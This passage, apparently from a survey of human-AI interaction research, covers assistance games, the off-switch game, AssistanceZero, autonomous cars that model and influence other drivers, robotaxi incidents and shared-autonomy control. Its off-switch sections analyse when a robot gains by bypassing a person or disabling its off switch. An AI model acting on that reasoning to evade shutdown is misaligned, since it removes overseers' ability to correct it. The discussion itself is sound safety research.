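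It has been proved that an assistance game reduces to a decision problem for a single agent who can't see part of the state, and that the robot needs to remember only its belief about $\theta$ from the past. Even so, these problems become intractable as the number of possible goals grows.

### The off-switch example

The same group used this model to ask when a robot would let a person switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the robot can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or press the off switch. They say the robot has an incentive to defer when waiting has a higher expected value for the person than either of the other two options.

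Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. She knows which and the robot doesn't, but she makes the wrong decision at a rate $e$.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a faultless person | +10 | 0 | 6 |
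| Defer to a person who errs at rate $e$ | $10(1 - e)$ | $-10e$ | $6 - 10e$ |

Deferring to a person who never makes mistakes is worth three times as much as acting without asking her (6 instead of 2), because she stops the action exactly when it would hurt her. Each mistake lowers the value by 10, whether she blocks a good action or allows a bad one. If she makes a mistake with probability $e$, the gain from deferring is $4 - 10e$, which reaches zero at $e = 0.4$.

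The 0.4 is also the probability that the action is bad. If the action is good with probability $p$, and $p$ is at least one half, the gain from deferring works out as

$$10(1 - p - e)$$

A robot benefits from deferring to a person only if the person is wrong less often than the robot would be if it acted without waiting. A robot that is 95% sure that its action is right has a reason to wait only for someone who errs less than 5% of the time. A robot that is completely sure gains nothing from waiting, even if the person never errs.

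Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that deferring to a rational person is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot believes the outcome could be good or bad. If the person makes mistakes, the robot's incentive to defer depends on the balance between her errors and its uncertainty. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. They model mistakes as rarer when more is at stake, whereas the table uses one fixed rate. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) also uses a fixed probability that the person acts rationally.

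The result depends on the person's choice carrying information about what is good for her. If lightning switched the robot off at random, the robot would learn nothing from the shutdown, and either acting or switching itself off would always be at least as good as waiting.

A designer could make a robot more willing to defer by making it less certain. In simulations, however, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty made it worse at picking which action to propose, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

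### AssistanceZero

For years, researchers had solved only assistance games with about ten or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one based on Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A human player has to build a particular house in an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, where each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. The assistant moves around in the same grid and can place or break blocks, but it can't see the plan. Both players gain one point for every correct change to a block and lose one for every incorrect change.

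A standard learning algorithm, PPO, failed at this. Early in training the assistant guessed wrong about most blocks and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. That kind of search needs to know how the other player will respond and what each outcome is worth, and in an assistance game both depend on the hidden goal. So the neural network in AssistanceZero has four outputs:

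- a probability for each action the assistant could take next;
- an estimate of the reward still to come;
- a probability for each block type at each location in the finished house;
- a prediction of the human's next action.

The search uses the last two to simulate what would happen, and training then pushes the first towards what the search found.

The authors compared it with two other assistants. One had learned to predict what a builder would do next, much as code-completion tools do, and the other had additional training on recordings of an expert human assistant. A software model of a human player stood in for the person, over 1,000 games:

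| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder's next actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

They then tested it with people, who each built the same house five times. The first was for practice, and the other four were in random order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. AssistanceZero significantly reduced the number of blocks participants had to place or break compared with building alone. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the expert 4.0. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero handled corrections. If it had built the walls too high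 and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

This is good evidence that assistance games can work with a huge number of goals, but it doesn't show that they beat RLHF, because Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train a full RLHF assistant for comparison. They argue that RLHF would be hard to apply here, since nobody can easily say whether one step to the left was more helpful than one step up. The goal was also unusually precise. A house plan specifies what belongs in every cell, and few people who ask an assistant for help could describe their wishes that fully, even to themselves.

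No larger version of AssistanceZero seems to have appeared by October 2026, and the direct follow-ups are theoretical. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who play many rounds and have to learn each other's signals. Russell worked on both this paper and AssistanceZero. The paper gives the first efficient algorithms with a guarantee: over a long run, the pair earns on average at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

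The pair's shortfall from that 63% grows at most as $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, or as $\sqrt{T}$ if the two agree beforehand on a code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies. For 10,000 rounds, these bounds are 1,000 and 100. But the guarantee requires the human to follow a prescribed learning algorithm too, which real users won't do, and it assumes that nothing in the interaction changes what she wants.

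### When the model of the person is wrong

All of these methods need an assumption about how people's actions relate to what they want, and the usual one, that people are approximately rational, often predicts their actions badly. Laidlaw and colleagues tested it on recordings of five players building houses. Two of their human models chose actions purely to earn reward, and one of these approximated noisy rationality. Both predicted the players' next actions poorly and built far too efficiently, finishing 99% to 100% of the house in ten minutes, while the players finished 80%.

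They then learned the human model from data. Models that only imitated the recordings predicted actions much better but built too slowly, finishing 30% to 41% of the house in ten minutes. Combining imitation with planning gave good predictions and a realistic pace of 66% to 75%, and they used this kind of model to train the assistant for the human study. A system that serves a language model's users would need a similarly realistic model of how people converse. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) found that training with simulated users over several turns consistently matched or beat single-turn training only when the simulator was sufficiently human-like.

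Past data can mislead if people change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that even methods that allow for mistakes have assumed that people follow a fixed policy. A newcomer to a city may take the motorway for a month because she hasn't discovered the back road, and software that assumes her policy is fixed would conclude that she doesn't mind the braking.

A model can also leave the person unable to correct the robot at all. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with two stacked blocks that can be built into either of two structures. Structure A needs two more blocks at the side, and structure B needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block, and then the robot places the last one. If she wants A, she puts hers at the side. But half of the people who want B would do the same, so the robot's belief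 in A rises only from $b$ to $2b/(1 + b)$. If that belief starts at 20%, it rises to about 33%, so the robot still favours B and puts its block on top. If she had put hers on top, the robot would have put its block at the side. She gets B either way, and behaving more rationally wouldn't help.

Their remedy is a robot that expects her to teach. Anyone who wants B can signal it with no extra effort by placing a block on top, so the robot treats a block at the side as a request for A. She can then get either structure, whatever the robot believed beforehand. However, this is another assumption about people, and the study had no human participants. Suppose that 20% of users want A, the robot knows this, and users who want B start at the side half the time without meaning anything by it. The teaching-aware robot then builds the right structure for 60% of users, while the ordinary robot does so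 for 80% by always building B. If users do teach, the teaching-aware robot builds the right structure for all of them. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot responds more to what the person does even if its model of her is inaccurate, and so leaves her more control. That seems right for users who want A, but those who want B and get A may not feel they have more control.

Errors in the model matter most when the robot is deciding whether to defer. In the off-switch example, deferring to a person who errs 10% of the time is worth 5, while acting without asking her is worth 2. If the robot wrongly estimates her error rate at 45%, it values deferring at 1.5 and acts at once. It also acts at once if its model of her is right but it is 95% sure of the action when only 60% would be justified. In both cases it never learns of its error, because it has bypassed the one person who could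 have told it.

A correct model doesn't always remove the problem. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when the human and the system each see only part of the situation, the system can have a reason to disable its off switch even if the human is perfectly rational. The human might, for instance, stop a car that is swerving around an obstacle she hasn't noticed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves note that if the robot can learn about her wishes from another source, it may do best to disable the switch and gather that information before deciding.

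One reply to these objections is that designers should improve how a system handles uncertainty, rather than give up on uncertainty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when a person is boundedly rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, and concludes that designers should not use learning methods that ignore uncertainty. Uncertainty is not enough on its own, as the example with an error rate of 45% shows. There is also a case for not always obeying. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Milli and others in which a system that acts on an imperfectly rational person's underlying preferences can serve her better than one that follows her literal instructions.

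Another approach is to rely less on guessing the goal. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains coding assistants to increase a person's ability to bring about the changes she wants, and to step aside when an important decision comes up. In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions more often, though it made 38% fewer. But the participants were at the keyboard, so the result applies poorly to a system that runs alone.

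Designers could also try to make a robot accept being switched off regardless of what it calculates about the person. In 2015 Soares and others looked for a way to alter a robot's reward to do this without otherwise changing its behavior. At best, they could make it indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. Paul Christiano has suggested training systems to defer by rewarding deference and penalizing attempts to avoid shutdown, which *The Veto Variable* describes as a plausible route. Such a system wouldn't need an estimate of anyone's error rate, but its designers would have to write a reward function for deference, and they could get that wrong too.

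## How does a fully autonomous system act among people who did not set its goals?

Even when a self-driving car has an exact specification of its passenger's goal, it still has to drive among other people. Suppose the passenger wants to take the next motorway exit, and another driver is in the lane the car has to enter. She didn't set the car's goal and can't switch it off. The simplest approach is to predict where she will go and stay out of her way, but a car that does only this can end up not moving at all.

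### The freezing robot problem

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes how mobile robots freeze in crowds. Once the surroundings get complex enough, the planning software finds every path forward unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours, even though a workable path usually exists.

When software extrapolates each pedestrian's movement separately, the area where each of them might be grows every second, until these areas fill the room and the robot freezes. Engineers tried to prevent this by building better models of individual walkers or capping the uncertainty. Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that this isn't enough, because a robot can freeze even if it knows every person's path exactly.

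Suppose two people, each half a metre wide, walk side by side down a corridor 2 metres wide, towards a robot that is 0.6 metres wide. The remaining metre of space is split into three gaps of about 33 centimetres each. If the software predicts with certainty that both people will walk straight on, it will find no gap wide enough for the robot. The people would probably each move over a little, as people do for one another, but a forecast that treats their movements as independent of the robot's leaves this out.

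Trautman's remedy was to predict the paths of the robot and the people jointly, giving more weight to combinations in which everyone makes room. He tested it in 488 runs in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology during peak hours, using overhead cameras to track the diners. At densities near one person per square metre, his best version performed about as well as a human driving the robot remotely. A planner without the cooperation model, which cautiously assumed that nobody would make room, behaved unsafely more than three times as often. In one run, a robot trying to get out of people's way hit the wall.

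Autonomous cars have the same problem. Dragan describes cars that get stuck at four-way stops or never get to merge on a motorway because they treat people as obstacles.

### Four models of the other driver

To do better, the software needs a model of how people react. Dragan's models each simplify the two-player game in a different way, and they lead to different predictions at a merge:

| Model of the other driver | What the software assumes | What it predicts if the car moves over |
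|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacle | She doesn't react to the car | She keeps her speed |
| Perfect collaborator | She shares the car's goal and plans ahead | She brakes whenever that gives the best joint result |
| Short-sighted collaborator | She shares the car's goal but looks only at the next moment | She brakes if that helps right away |
| Best responder | She has her own goal and takes the car's plan as given | She brakes if that is better for her than not braking |

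Most people are not perfect collaborators, but software that assumes they are can still be useful if it replans often. Dragan and her co-workers tested this online with 234 participants, who solved route-planning puzzles with a robot avatar. One version of the robot stuck to the joint plan it had computed at the start, so people had to adapt to it. Another recomputed the plan every time the person reached a target. Teams with the replanning robot finished significantly faster, and participants preferred it, especially early on.

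The short-sighted model fits tasks where people do what is comfortable now and regret it a moment later. Someone taking a mug from a robot may grab it in the easiest way and then have to twist her arm to put it on a shelf. A robot that predicts this can influence her for her own benefit, by holding the mug so that the easiest grip also works for the shelf.

A driver in the next lane doesn't share the car's goal, so neither kind of collaborator describes her well. The best-response model gives her a separate reward function $R_H$. For every plan $u_R$ that the car might follow, the software first works out what she would do:

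$$u_H^*(u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x^0, u_R, u_H)$$

It then picks the plan that turns out best for the car, given her response:

$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R(x^0, u_R, u_H^*(u_R))$$

The car optimises its own plan, and that calculation includes a second optimisation that predicts how a person will respond. Game theorists call this a leader-follower or Stackelberg game, because one side commits to a plan and the other responds. It avoids much of the trouble with multiple equilibria, since the model leaves out any attempt by the person to influence the car in return. The car carries out only the first step of its plan, observes what the person does, and recomputes the whole plan.

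The software needs her reward function for this, so engineers estimate one beforehand from recordings of people driving. The model also assumes that she can tell what the car is about to do. That is plausible for a plan covering about the next second, but less plausible for a longer one.

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, tested whether real drivers respond as this model predicts. Ten licensed drivers used a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the comparison condition, the autonomous car's reward function covered speed and avoiding collisions. In the test condition, it also contained a reward for a particular effect on the human driver:

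- **Slowing her down.** The car merged in front of her, and participants drove significantly slower.
- **Moving her to one side.** The car ahead of her straddled two lanes, and participants moved over in the intended direction.
- **Letting her go first.** The car backed up slightly at an intersection, and significantly more participants crossed before it.

The planner found these manoeuvres because they changed what the modelled driver would do; nobody had programmed them as signals. Participants reacted in the intended direction, though not exactly as the model predicted.

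This is decent evidence that a car can deliberately influence drivers, at least in a simulator where a crash hurts nobody. It doesn't show that such a car would be safer or quicker on a real road. The test car was rewarded for the influence itself, and each trial involved only one human driver.

### When is it worth merging?

Suppose merging gains the car 5 points if the other driver slows down and costs it 100 if she doesn't. Waiting yields 0. If she fails to react with probability $p$, merging is worth

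$$5(1 - p) - 100p = 5 - 105p$$

This is positive only if $p$ is below 5/105, or about 0.048. A planner that treats her as an obstacle in effect sets $p$ to 1 and never merges. A best-response planner that assumes she will brake sets $p$ to 0 and values the merge at 5. If one driver in ten fails to react, the merge is worth −5.5, so the obstacle planner gets the better result here by accident.

Schmerling, Leung and colleagues (2017), in *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction*, object to best-response planning because it predicts a single outcome. They argue that this has proved dangerous when the prediction misses a critical outcome. For example, when two drivers have to swap lanes before a motorway exit, each may pass in front or drop behind, and neither knows at the start which it will be.

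Schmerling and colleagues instead learned the probabilities of different responses from 1,105 simulated encounters between pairs of human drivers. Every 0.3 seconds, the planner simulated nearly 100,000 human responses and picked the car's actions by how well they scored on average. It could also use what the other driver had done so far, which may reveal that driver's mood or experience. This approach needs much more data than the best-response model, and Schmerling and colleagues admit that it isn't clear how to measure the quality of a lane swap.

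What the other driver has done so far matters a lot when the threshold is this low. Say that 10% of drivers are distracted. Distracted drivers fail to react to a merge 40% of the time, and attentive ones 1% of the time. Averaged over all drivers, $p$ is 0.049, so the car should wait. But it could first edge slightly towards the other lane. If attentive drivers visibly slow down for this 90% of the time and distracted ones 20% of the time, the result changes the decision:

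| Her response to the nudge | Chance that she is distracted | $p$ | Value of merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| She slows down | 2.4% | 0.019 | 3.0 |
| She doesn't | 47% | 0.19 | −15.3 |

The car merges in the first case and waits in the second. Because she slows down 83% of the time, the nudge is worth about 2.5 points on average if it does no harm.

*Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) describes a car that works this way and gives up the merge if it senses that the other driver is distracted. In an experiment with eight drivers, participants either watched the road or played a game on a phone. A car that nudged into their lane, braked in front of them or inched into an intersection was better at telling which they were doing than a car that only observed them. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative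 Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) also uses probing. Its planner predicts a range of reactions to each action the car is considering, and can choose actions that reduce uncertainty. In simulation, it was safer and more efficient than planners that predict first and plan afterwards.

Some people won't react however clearly the car signals. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh (2025), in *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans*, model people who haven't noticed a robot or don't feel responsible for avoiding it. The person minimises a cost with three parts:

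$$\text{distance from her goal} + \text{effort} + \beta\,\theta_3 e^{-\theta_4 d}$$

The last part grows as the distance $d$ to the robot shrinks. She tries to keep clear of the robot if $\beta$ is 1, and walks as though it weren't there if $\beta$ is 0. The robot updates its belief about $\beta$ from her movements, and may only use plans that keep the predicted probability of a collision under a limit at each step. The limit in the simulations was 5%, which would be dangerously high for a car.

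If the merge is worth 20 points instead of 5 because the passenger is in more of a hurry, the merging calculation accepts a $p$ of up to 0.167. Under a fixed limit, the passenger's hurry doesn't change how much risk the other driver has to bear.

### Does predicting reactions improve driving?

Modeling how other drivers interact helps an autonomous vehicle drive better in some situations, though the evidence is mostly from simulation. nuPlan is a widely used simulator based on recordings of real traffic. Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) note in *INTERACT* that, among planners that reason about other vehicles, the strongest on nuPlan have assumed that each vehicle keeps its current velocity. Planners with more elaborate models of interaction hadn't driven better.

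Predicting how other drivers will react to a car takes a lot of computation, because the forecast has to be run again for each plan the car considers. Distelzweig and colleagues assume that other drivers react to what a car is evidently trying to do, rather than to its exact path. Their planner picks five distinct manoeuvres, such as an early fast merge or a late slow one, and predicts the surrounding traffic's response once for each. It then refines each manoeuvre, penalising changes so large that the forecast would no longer apply.

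They also swapped the forecast for simpler ones and kept the rest of the planner the same. Scores are out of 100:

| Forecast of other traffic | Hard scenarios of many kinds | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, reacts to the car's plan | 85.35 | 89.07 |
| Learned, ignores the car's plan | 85.49 | 84.71 |
| Every vehicle keeps its velocity | 84.11 | 85.28 |

Predicting how others would react to the car's own plan made no real difference in the mixed scenarios, but it added more than four points in lane changes. Nearly all of that gain came from getting further along the route, and the car caused no collisions under any of the three forecasts. This fits the freezing robot problem rather well, since a car that expects no reaction stays safe by holding back. However, there were only 30 lane-change scenarios.

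Simple forecasts are still useful as a check. *Driving is a Game* (2025) presents a planner in which the car and the other vehicles repeatedly adjust to each other's predicted behaviour, with a setting for how assertive the car should be. In the comparison by Distelzweig and colleagues, a version that first used constant-velocity forecasts to discard candidate plans scored higher on every benchmark reported for both versions. A rival approach, TerraZero, makes no explicit forecasts and learned to drive by playing against copies of itself. It beat INTERACT on one standard set of scenarios and on a small set of unusual ones, but lost by almost eight points on the larger version of the unusual set.

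These simulators can only reward a car for predicting how their software drivers behave. Real drivers may respond differently to a car with nobody at the wheel. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) therefore uses data on people in simulated driving scenarios to learn how their actions depend on what the autonomous vehicle does. It does not assume a theory of human decisions, which is sensible because such theories often fail.

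### Does the car exploit other people's caution?

In the merging example, the car gains 5 points because another driver brakes, and the calculation does not include her inconvenience. The rule also treats careful drivers worst. A car that can tell drivers apart will merge in front of a driver who fails to brake 1% of the time and give way to one who fails 20% of the time. Drivers who notice this have a reason to become less careful.

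Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) argue in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* that selfish reward functions did little harm as long as cars only predicted people and kept out of their way. Once planners began to account for people's reactions, cars started to cut people off and to inch forward at intersections to go first. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) presents a planner designed to shape other drivers' intentions as well as respond to them.

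Influence isn't always exploitation. When a car backs up a little at an intersection, the other driver gets to go first and is better off. The objection applies when the car makes her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Sun and colleagues turn that comparison into a term in the car's cost function:

$$C_R = C_R^{\text{self}} + \lambda_c \max\{0,\; C_H - C_H^{\text{alt}}\}$$

$C_H$ measures how badly the other driver fares under the car's plan, and $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ measures how badly she would have fared in some alternative. The weight $\lambda_c$ determines how much this difference counts in the car's planning. The car gets no credit for making her better off than the alternative, because people tend to mind losses more than they value gains.

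Suppose that braking for the merge costs her 3 points and a crash costs her 100, just as it costs the car 100. Merging is then worth

$$(1 - p)(5 - 3\lambda_c) - 100p(1 + \lambda_c)$$

| Weight on her costs | Merge only if $p$ is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 2 | Never merge |

At a courtesy weight of 1, the car waits even if she has slowed down for the nudge, because $p$ is still 1.9%. At a weight of 2, it waits even if it is certain that she would brake. If the weight is high enough, the car never gets onto the motorway, as before.

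In simulations by Sun and colleagues, an autonomous car that gave more weight to courtesy left a larger gap when it merged in front of another driver, or merged behind her if she was going fast enough. When turning left across her path, it waited in the middle of the intersection until she had passed.

The car's behavior also depends on which alternative its effect on her is compared with. They considered a world without the car, one where the car does everything it can to help her, and one where it carries on as before. In their example, she wants to turn right onto a road while the car approaches from her left. If the comparison is with a world without the car, making her wait counts as a loss, so the car slows down for her. If the comparison is with the car carrying on, she would have had to wait anyway, so her wait doesn't count as a loss and the car goes first. Choosing the alternative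 therefore amounts to deciding who has priority. Traffic law already settles much of this, since a driver who joins a road normally has to give way to the traffic on it.

### Who should set the weight?

The passenger, the manufacturer, other road users or the public authorities could set the weight an autonomous car gives to other people's interests, and they have different reasons to want it high or low. The passenger gains from a low weight, and the manufacturer has a reason to favor one because it sells to the passenger. Other drivers gain from a high weight. If passengers could choose freely, each would have a reason to pick a low weight whatever the others did, although many would prefer a road on which all cars were considerate.

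One way to avoid choosing is to copy human drivers. Sun and colleagues took 153 lane changes recorded on a Californian motorway, fitted cost functions to 100 of them and tested these on the rest. A function with a courtesy term reproduced the drivers' paths better than one without it, which suggests that people make some allowance for one another. But Sun and colleagues point out that a model of how people drive may not be what a car should optimise for. They suggest that designers might give courtesy more weight than human drivers do, particularly when the car is empty, but say the trade-off is difficult to set.

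Other drivers don't always want an autonomous car to be more courteous. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports a virtual-reality driving study set at intersections where it was unclear who should yield. One car always yielded, another never did, and a third responded to the participant's driving the way people usually respond to each other. Participants had better experiences with the responsive car. A car that always yields may be hard to interpret, and drivers who learn that it always yields can cut in front of it whenever they like, delaying its passenger.

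An autonomous system may also affect several people at once, and courtesy to one can obstruct another. Sun and colleagues simulated a car that had to use the oncoming lane to get round an obstruction, with a human driver approaching and a third vehicle behind the car. When the approaching driver's costs were given enough weight, the car backed up and blocked the third vehicle so that she could pass undisturbed. It did this because the formula included no other person's costs. Sun and colleagues concede that this behaviour may not be practical on real roads.

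Passengers will sometimes accept a worse trip for other people's benefit if they get something in return. Sadigh describes routing autonomous cars onto longer roads to relieve congestion, and a pricing scheme in which passengers choose between cheaper and faster trips. In traffic simulations, the average delay in the best outcome with altruistic cars was a quarter of that in the worst outcome with selfish routing. Paying the passenger works for a choice of route because she agrees to it before the trip, but a driver in the next lane who has to brake for the car isn't offered anything.

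The strongest case is for public authorities to set a minimum weight on courtesy and let passengers choose a higher one. A manufacturer may use the same software in thousands of cars, so its choice of weight works much like a traffic rule. But a regulator can't rely on inspecting the weight, because software that learned to drive by playing against itself may contain no courtesy term. The regulator would have to measure behaviour instead, such as how often the car makes others brake hard.

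### Robotaxis among pedestrians, school buses and emergency crews

Companies already run fully autonomous taxis on public roads, and some of their best-documented failures have little to do with negotiating for a gap in traffic. Individual cases show which assumptions about other people are wrong, but not whether robotaxis crash more often than human drivers.

In September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation the next month. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 cases in which Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses that school year, including several after a software update meant to fix the problem. Waymo issued a software recall in December.

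The law requires drivers to stop here, and a planner can treat that as a fixed constraint. A planner that weighs gains against the chance of a reaction is unsuitable because a child who runs out from behind a bus hasn't seen the car and isn't responding to it. If the loss is 100,000 points instead of 100, passing the bus for a gain of 5 is justified only if the chance of hitting a child is below about 1 in 20,000, and software can't estimate a probability that small from what it sees of one bus.

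A self-driving car can obstruct an emergency crew even when it stops. By August 2023, the San Francisco Fire Department had logged more than 50 incidents that year in which robotaxis interfered with its work. In one, firefighters broke the window of a Cruise car to keep it from driving over their hoses. In others, cars stopped where fire engines had to pass. Firefighters at a fire are entitled to direct traffic, so the car has to recognise their hand signals as instructions, even though they are neither its passengers nor its operators. Companies also have remote staff who can help a stuck car, but a crew may not have time to wait for them.

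In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but hit her too. The robotaxi should then have stopped, but its software misclassified the impact as a collision from the side and pulled the car over, a manoeuvre meant to clear the lane for other traffic. The car dragged her about 6 metres. No amount of weight on other people's interests would have prevented this, because the software had not detected that a person was under the car.

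## How does a system that shares control infer a person's goal and help with it?

Under shared autonomy, unlike in a robotaxi, a person is at the controls and can correct the software's mistakes. The software has to infer the person's goal from their inputs and help without getting in their way. The most common application is robots that assist people with disabilities, the subject of 49 of the 195 papers that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed.

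People who can't use their own arms can control a robot arm with a joystick, but it is slow. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a robot arm that takes seven numbers at every moment: three for movement, three for the rotation of the hand and one for the gripper. A simple joystick supplies only two or three, so the user has to keep switching which ones it controls.

Suppose that a user, who is both principal and operator, wants one of two cups on a table. The software typically helps in four steps:

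1. It lists the goals she might have, here the left cup and the right cup.
2. It holds a belief over these goals and updates it after each joystick input.
3. It chooses a movement that would help.
4. It combines that movement with her input and sends the result to the motors.

*Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls the last three steps goal inference, robot decision and action blending.

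### From joystick inputs to a belief

The software starts with a belief of 0.5 in each cup. The user then pushes the stick to the left. If people who want the left cup make such a push four times as often as people who want the right one, Bayes' rule raises the belief in the left cup to 0.80, just as it did for the passenger who asked for the back road. A second push of the same kind starts from 0.80:

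$$P(\text{left} \mid \text{two pushes}) = \frac{0.8 \times 4}{0.8 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 1} \approx 0.94$$

A push straight ahead may be equally likely for both cups, in which case the belief stays where it was.

The factor of four has to come from a model of how people steer. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, use a version of noisy rationality:

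$$P(u_H \mid x, g) \propto e^{-\beta\, c(u_H, x, g)}$$

Here $g$ is a goal, and the cost $c$ measures how far the input departs from the best input for reaching it. The angle between the push and the direction of the goal has a weight of 70%, and the strength of the push has a weight of 30%. Fitting the model to 1,968 recorded cursor movements gave $\beta = 10$. With these values, a push that points about 11 degrees closer to the left cup than to the right one is four times as likely if the person wants the left cup as if they want the right one.

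On 194 further recordings, the model picked the correct goal 74.6% of the time after a quarter of the path and 98.7% after three quarters, when less of the trip was left to help with.

Multiplying probabilities like this also treats every input as separate evidence. A controller that reads the stick 20 times a second would count a one-second push as 20 pushes. If each multiplied the odds by four, the odds would reach about a trillion to one, and a user who changed her mind would have to push the other way for just as long to bring them back to even. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoid this by averaging the inputs over one second and capping the belief in any goal at 0.95. From that cap, three contrary inputs are enough to make the other cup the more likely goal.

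### Blending two commands

The simplest arbitration rule is a weighted average of the person's command and the software's:

$$a^t = (1 - \alpha)\, u_H^t + \alpha\, u_R^t$$

A system can share control by blending the user's command with the software's, using a weight $\alpha$ that runs from 0, where the user drives the robot arm alone, to 1, where the software does. Dragan and Srinivasa formalised this approach in 2013 as policy blending. Their robot inferred the most plausible goal from the path so far and then helped the user along a good path towards it. Blending is easy to add to a robot because it needs only the two commands, and the user keeps some influence as long as $\alpha$ is below 1.

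But the average of two good movements can be a bad one. Suppose a vase stands 20 cm ahead of the arm, and the arm has to pass at least 15 cm to one side of it. The user steers forward and left, each at 10 cm per second, while the software steers forward and right at the same speeds. Either movement alone would put the arm 20 cm to the side of the vase after two seconds, but their average would take it straight into the vase.

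| $\alpha$ | Sideways speed | Distance to the left at the vase | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 cm/s | 20 cm | Passes |
| 0.1 | 8 cm/s | 16 cm | Passes |
| 0.25 | 5 cm/s | 10 cm | Hits the vase |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Hits the vase head-on |

Giving the user three quarters of the control is not enough here. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their own blending can run an object into an obstacle in this way. They also tested a rule that sets $\alpha$ by how well the two commands agree:

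$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-6\cos\theta}}$$

The angle between the commands is $\theta$. If the commands point in opposite directions, $\alpha$ falls to about 0.002 and the user has almost full control. But at the vase both commands also point forward, so they are at right angles instead of opposite. The cosine is then zero, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the arm drives straight into the vase unless the user pulls back, directly against the software's movement.

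Averaging makes no sense for a gripper that is either open or closed. Fu and colleagues leave the gripper to the user. Zhou and colleagues let the software operate it too, but on the real arm the software can't reverse the user's choice for five seconds, which helps keep the arm from dropping things. A designer can also avoid averaging by switching full control between the user and the software.

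### Helping before the goal is clear

A system that has to be confident about the goal before it helps may sit idle for much of the trip. In 2015 Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell proposed hindsight optimisation, which lets the robot help while it is still unsure. The user's goal is hidden, as in an assistance game, and to keep the computation manageable the method assumes that the goal will become known after the next step. The robot then chooses the movement with the lowest expected cost:

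$$u_R = \arg\min_u \sum_g b(g)\, Q_g(x, u)$$

Here $b(g)$ is the belief in goal $g$, and $Q_g(x, u)$ is the cost of making movement $u$ now and then going to $g$ as efficiently as possible. Say that the cost is time in seconds, and both cups are some way ahead:

| Next movement | Time if she wants the left cup | Time if she wants the right cup | Expected time at a belief of 0.5 | Expected time at 0.8 in the left cup |
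|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Left | 5 | 9 | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| Right | 9 | 5 | 7.0 | 8.2 |

When both cups are equally likely to be her goal, the robot moves forward, which helps with either one. It turns left once its belief that she wants the left cup reaches 0.75. Her first push to the left raises that belief to 0.80, so the robot turns.

The drawback of assuming that the goal will soon be clear is that the robot has no reason to make a movement just to find out what the user wants. Sadigh's car, by contrast, edges towards the next lane to see how the other driver responds.

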